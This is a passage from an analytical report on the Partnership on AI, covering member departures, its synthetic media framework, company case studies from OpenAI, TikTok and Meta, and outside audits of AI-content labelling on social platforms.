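Baidu left PAI in June 2020. Lyons said the company had cited a weaker financial outlook and hoped to return in 2021, according to Slashdot's *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* (2020), which quoted a WIRED article. Baidu also blamed the high membership fees. *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI* gives WIRED's estimate that companies paid a few hundred thousand dollars, a tiny fraction of Baidu's 2019 revenue of $15.4 billion. Outside experts thought tension between the United States and China was a more likely reason. None of the membership lists in PAI's later annual reports include Baidu.

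Three well-known rights groups have also gone. EFF and Human Rights Watch joined in May 2017, according to Associations Now (2017), and Amnesty followed later that year. VentureBeat described all three as members in October 2020. PAI's published lists narrow down when they left:

| Date of list | EFF | Human Rights Watch | Amnesty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2021 | Listed | Missing | Missing |
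| March 2024 | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| 2025 | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| 2026 | Missing | Missing | Missing |

A group's absence from one list is weak evidence that it left, because the lists are inconsistent. The Future of Life Institute and the technology nonprofit Meedan, for example, appear in the 2023 annual report, are missing from the next one and return in the 2025 report. But a group that is missing from three or four lists in a row has almost certainly left. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty therefore probably left between October 2020 and February 2021, or slightly earlier if VentureBeat relied on an old list. EFF left at some point in the following three years.

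None of the three appears to have explained its departure publicly. EFF did explain why it left the Global Network Initiative, a similar body concerned with free expression and privacy. It said that, after the revelations about National Security Agency surveillance, it no longer believed the member companies could speak freely about their security systems. Its apparent silence about PAI could reflect a quiet disagreement, a shortage of staff time or a lapsed membership.

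Other critics of the industry have stayed, including the ACLU, Article 19, AI Now and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG). HRDAG joined hoping to explore with PAI when people should refuse to use AI, according to HRDAG (2019). The ACLU even took a seat on PAI's board after campaigning for facial recognition bans. Groups that want red lines can evidently still find membership worthwhile, perhaps because they can campaign for a ban elsewhere while using PAI to argue with companies about everything short of one.

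## Whether voluntary guidance changes what companies do

Lyons told VentureBeat in 2019 that companies would "feel compelled to enact these standards" because they had helped to set them. She did not claim that PAI could force them to do anything. The strongest version of her argument is that a company finds it harder to ignore a rule when its own engineers debated the wording and its name is on the result. Lyons especially wanted PAI to reach engineers and researchers, because they make decisions about AI products every day. She also called PAI a "learning community", where companies would bring their hardest questions and face "a lot of scrutiny".

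She claimed only that this provided "a measure of accountability". When the interviewer asked whether people might see PAI as toothless if it made no bold moves, she replied that there was "absolutely that risk". She said PAI had started slowly because six fierce competitors first had to agree on a memorandum of understanding. She conceded that PAI might not have as much time as it needed, given the urgency of the subject.

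If Lyons was right, companies that helped write PAI's guidance should adopt it, change their products because of it, and publicly admit where they fell short. PAI's longest-running programme, which began in 2018, covers synthetic media (AI-generated images, video and audio). It is a good test of the claim, and a harder one than pretrial risk assessment, because PAI's founders make or distribute synthetic media.

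### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

PAI used a steering committee to bring outsiders into the design of Facebook's contest to spot manipulated videos. Its members came from Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft, three news organisations (the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada and The New York Times), First Draft, XPRIZE and the human rights group WITNESS. According to PAI's *On AI & Media Integrity*, the committee helped shape the scoring, leaderboard, entry requirements and rules on access to submitted models.

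Journalists and fact-checkers need deepfake detection software, but a forger who has it can keep adjusting a fake until it passes. In *A Report on the Deepfake Detection Challenge*, the Partnership on AI argued for giving more people outside the largest companies access to these tools while keeping them from forgers.

More than 2,000 people took part in the Deepfake Detection Challenge. The best model correctly classified 65.18% of videos the contestants had never seen, according to Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020). If half the videos in such a test are fake, guessing scores 50%.

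Lyons later cited the contest as a sign that PAI was changing companies' choices. Facebook let a human rights group and several newsrooms advise on decisions it could have made alone, a small but real change. But the contest was a research project, and PAI's blog post doesn't identify any rule that Facebook would otherwise have written differently.

### What the 2023 framework asks

PAI's next big project was meant to affect products. Partnership on AI's *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* (2023) sets out twenty practices, some for everyone and others for particular groups:

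- **Builders** of the technology should tell users what their tools can and cannot do, publish a policy on permitted uses, and provide ways to disclose that something is synthetic.
- **Creators** should disclose synthetic elements, especially where not knowing about them would change how people see the work, and explain how they got consent from the people shown.
- **Distributors**, such as broadcasters and social media platforms, should label synthetic content when they "confidently detect" it and act promptly when they learn that harmful content is spreading.

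Direct disclosure is something viewers can see or hear, such as a label. Indirect disclosure is something software can read, such as data attached to an image file that records where the image came from. The main technical standard for such records is C2PA, named after the industry coalition that maintains it.

The wording of PAI's guidance gives companies a lot of discretion. Builders should "take steps to provide" ways of disclosing and "make best efforts" to embed signals. PAI also said it "will not be auditing or certifying organizations". Organisations that signed up as supporters only had to take part in PAI's discussions and contribute a case study every year.

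The guidance's first ten supporters were Adobe, the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, the dating app Bumble, OpenAI, TikTok, WITNESS and three synthetic media start-ups, Synthesia, D-ID and Respeecher, according to MIT Technology Review. Meedan, another supporter, reported that Google, Meta and Microsoft joined later. There were 18 supporters by November 2024, so companies did adopt the guidance, at least in the sense of signing up to it.

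Hany Farid, who researches deepfakes at the University of California, Berkeley, told MIT Technology Review at the launch that "voluntary guidelines and principles rarely work." He pointed out that companies outside the pact, such as Stability AI, could still let people make abusive images. He wanted mandatory watermarks on all AI-generated content, and he wanted Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Apple, all members of PAI, to ban from their clouds and app stores services that help people make sexual deepfakes of others without their consent. He also questioned why companies that acknowledged such serious harms were not asking, "Should we do this in the first place?"

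Daniel Leufer of Access Now, which had left PAI more than two years earlier, objected that the framework did not ask developers to keep toxic material out of their training data, which he called "one of the most significant ways harm is caused by these systems". PAI has since filled part of that gap. In June 2025, *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (Leibowicz and Cardona, 2025) recommended that developers check training data to exclude child sexual abuse material, though Leufer's complaint covered much more than that.

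Partnership on AI's *From Principles to Practices* (2024) says it is "often true" that technology companies have promoted voluntary rules to stave off regulation. PAI defended voluntary guidance on the grounds that governments had not kept up with the technology, that organisations wanted guidance in the meantime, and that lawmakers could later build on policies companies had tried. It could not make anyone follow the framework, but it could insist on the case studies, which civil society groups could use to hold companies to account.

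Even the duty to report every year seems to have shrunk to a single case study. In March 2024, PAI published case studies from ten supporters, along with one of its own on elections. That November it added five more, from Meta, Microsoft, the image authentication company Truepic, the child safety group Thorn and researchers at Stanford (Partnership on AI, 2024). None of the first ten supporters contributed to the second round. Partnership on AI's *Towards Responsible AI Content* describes each supporter's commitment as a single in-depth case study, and by June 2025 PAI had cases from all 18. PAI had a practical reason for asking less, since it said the first cases took "enormous effort and time".

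### What OpenAI, TikTok and Meta reported

OpenAI (2024) explained how it chose a method for identifying images made with DALL·E 3. It considered attaching data to the file, but anyone can remove that by taking a screenshot. It had similar doubts about watermarks. It therefore built a classifier, a program that predicts from the image itself whether DALL·E made it. In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier was over 99% accurate on unaltered images and over 95% accurate after common changes such as cropping. OpenAI had not yet released it, so nobody outside the company had checked these figures.

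OpenAI's case study was also frank about a failure. In January 2023 the company had released a classifier meant to recognise text written by AI, and it withdrew the tool that July because of its low accuracy and fears that people would rely on it for important decisions. PAI praised this account as the kind of honesty it hoped for. But anyone who used the tool already knew that OpenAI had withdrawn it, so the case study added only the company's reasoning.

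It is harder to find a product that OpenAI changed because of PAI. OpenAI wrote that the framework gave no guidance on who should have access to a classifier, or on what to do when accuracy conflicts with openness. OpenAI also had other reasons to act. In July 2023 it had promised the White House to develop ways for people to recognise AI-generated images and sound, and one of its stated aims was to at least match other companies' commitments. By March 2024 it was attaching C2PA records to DALL·E images after all, despite the records' weaknesses.

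TikTok gave PAI more credit. It added a switch that lets people mark their posts as AI-generated, and began asking them to disclose such content. According to PAI's *How TikTok launched new AI labeling policies to prevent misleading content*, PAI's framework gave TikTok a set of harmful uses to consult, and TikTok also responded to the framework's advice on disclosure. This is the clearest claim that PAI's guidance affected a product, although it comes from TikTok and PAI.

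In May 2024 Meta began marking posts "Made with AI", and creators were surprised to find the label on pictures with only minor AI edits. Meta changed the wording to "AI info", as Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback* explains. Meta admitted the problem publicly, as Lyons would have hoped, but users prompted the change. PAI then used Meta's experience to recommend a clearer line between edits that alter what a picture means and cosmetic ones such as colour correction. The case shows Meta's influence on the guidance more clearly than the reverse.

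### What outsiders found

PAI had ruled out auditing its supporters, but journalists tested several of them. In October 2025 the online publication Indicator reported that it had put 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on five platforms, which labelled only 169 of them (33%). Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and said that labelling was a work in progress.

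Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos. The results in Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* were better for every platform except Instagram:

| Platform | Supports PAI's framework | Share of AI content labelled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LinkedIn | Yes, through Microsoft | 67% |
| Pinterest | Not among the named supporters | 67% |
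| YouTube | Yes, through Google | About 50% |
| TikTok | Yes | About a third |
| Instagram | Yes, through Meta | 14% (15 of 105) |

Pinterest had also come first in October, with 55%. One platform is a very small comparison group, and the platforms host different kinds of content. Still, if signing the framework made a large difference, at least one signatory would probably have done better than the company that hadn't signed.

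Other checks also found that AI content often goes unlabelled. The research group AI Forensics looked at search results and found labels on about half of the TikTok posts with AI imagery. On Instagram the figure was 23%, but the sample was only 13 posts.

LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything made with OpenAI's models in the March test, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*, a summary by a news industry standards body. Labelling can evidently work when the company that makes an image and the platform that shows it both take part, as PAI had recommended. But a coalition of companies was already developing C2PA before PAI published its framework, so PAI can claim only part of the credit.

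These tests did not measure compliance with the framework, which asks platforms to label synthetic content that they "confidently detect". A platform that detects very little can therefore miss most AI images and still say it follows PAI's advice. That excuse is weakest where Google and Meta failed to recognise the output of their own tools.

TikTok used the framework to show that it was acting responsibly. In November 2025, a month after Indicator's first audit, TikTok (2025) announced that it had become a PAI sponsor. It called itself a founding member of the framework and said it had "shared public updates on how we live up to it". TikTok had published a case study, but it did not disclose in the announcement how much AI content it was failing to label. Critics of ethics washing object to this kind of reassurance.

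Claire Leibowicz, who leads PAI's work on synthetic media, told Indicator that the October audit "proves we need rigorous verification", and that companies should not use complexity "as a shield for inaction". She and Cardona had already advised organisations to audit themselves and to "consider third-party verification for high-stakes applications". This advice differed sharply from the framework's promise not to audit anyone. Leibowicz's public criticism also covered platforms owned by three of PAI's founders, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which supports Lyons's claim that companies could not veto PAI's work just because it embarrassed them.

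### What participants said about PAI's independence

Leibowicz has also studied PAI's synthetic media work as a doctoral student at Oxford. For *Regulating Reality* (2025), Leibowicz interviewed 23 people for an hour each. Thirteen came from organisations that took part in the Deepfake Detection Challenge or the framework: seven from industry, three from civil society groups and three from the media. The other ten were policymakers in North America and Europe who had not taken part.

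A civil society participant said PAI was "ultimately financially interested in Facebook being happy", but that there was "just enough distance" because PAI would lose its purpose if it did too much of the industry's bidding. By this argument, PAI's need for credibility with rights groups limits how far it can please its funders. The argument is reasonable as long as rights groups are willing to leave, as Access Now did, and PAI cares about losing them.

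Opinions of voluntary commitments in general were harsher. An industry participant who had worked on them said they were "not effective at motivating action of any kind", though they helped reveal the motives of those who signed. "Without any teeth, it's very difficult," this person added. One policymaker called such commitments "all bogus" and joked that companies send Valentine's cards to NIST, the US standards agency, because its guidelines are voluntary. Neither was speaking about PAI, but its framework is also voluntary and so has the same weakness.

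Others saw voluntary guidance as a useful first step. Another industry participant said it helped organisations converge on practices that could later go into legislation. Several people stressed that trust takes time. A media executive said that once people trusted one another enough, they could solve problems together instead of defending their companies' positions, which is close to what Lyons had hoped for. But one civil society participant thought companies' willingness to join such work had shifted, partly because of threatened regulation and political pressure over content moderation. Companies may be least open with their critics when the stakes are highest, which would weaken Lyons's approach because it depends on that openness.

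Leibowicz works full time at PAI, led both of the projects she studied and knew many of the people she interviewed. She discloses all this, and says she did the research in her own time and PAI had no editorial control. She also acknowledges that people who chose to join PAI's projects probably already thought well of such projects. Several people she approached declined because of their employers' restrictions. The favourable comments are therefore somewhat weaker evidence, while the critical ones are more persuasive because people made them to a member of PAI's staff. The interviews cannot show whether a company changed its products, which would require evidence from the companies' own systems.

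### Whether guidance leads to law

PAI moved before most lawmakers. It published its framework in February 2023. Three years later, Indicator reported that rules on AI labels had passed or were about to take effect in places including California, the European Union, India, South Korea and Vietnam. In July 2026, Meta announced it was signing the EU's code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Reinisch (2026) traced Meta's work on labels back to February 2024, a year after PAI published its framework.

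This sequence fits PAI's claim that voluntary guidance can prepare the way for law, but it does not prove that PAI influenced either Meta or the lawmakers. The White House commitments, the C2PA standard and public alarm about deepfakes in elections also created pressure for the same changes. A legislator or regulator adopting a definition or requirement from PAI's text would be better evidence. One policymaker made a more general point to Leibowicz, that it was "very important" for civil society and government to push the boundaries on what the rules should be.

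PAI has also asked for binding rules. Leibowicz and Cardona wrote that policymakers "must consider regulating" synthetic media in elections through strict disclosure requirements. Their proposal is milder than Farid's demand for mandatory watermarks on everything and covers only one use of the technology, but a body that existed to prevent regulation would be very unlikely to recommend it.

PAI has since applied the same method of publishing and comparing to other parts of the industry. In a 2025 progress report on how developers document their models' effects, it called for research into how to collect information about the effects of open models, and promised further progress reports to "drive accountability". Regular reports could put more pressure on companies than the synthetic media case studies did, because companies chose what to disclose about themselves in the case studies.
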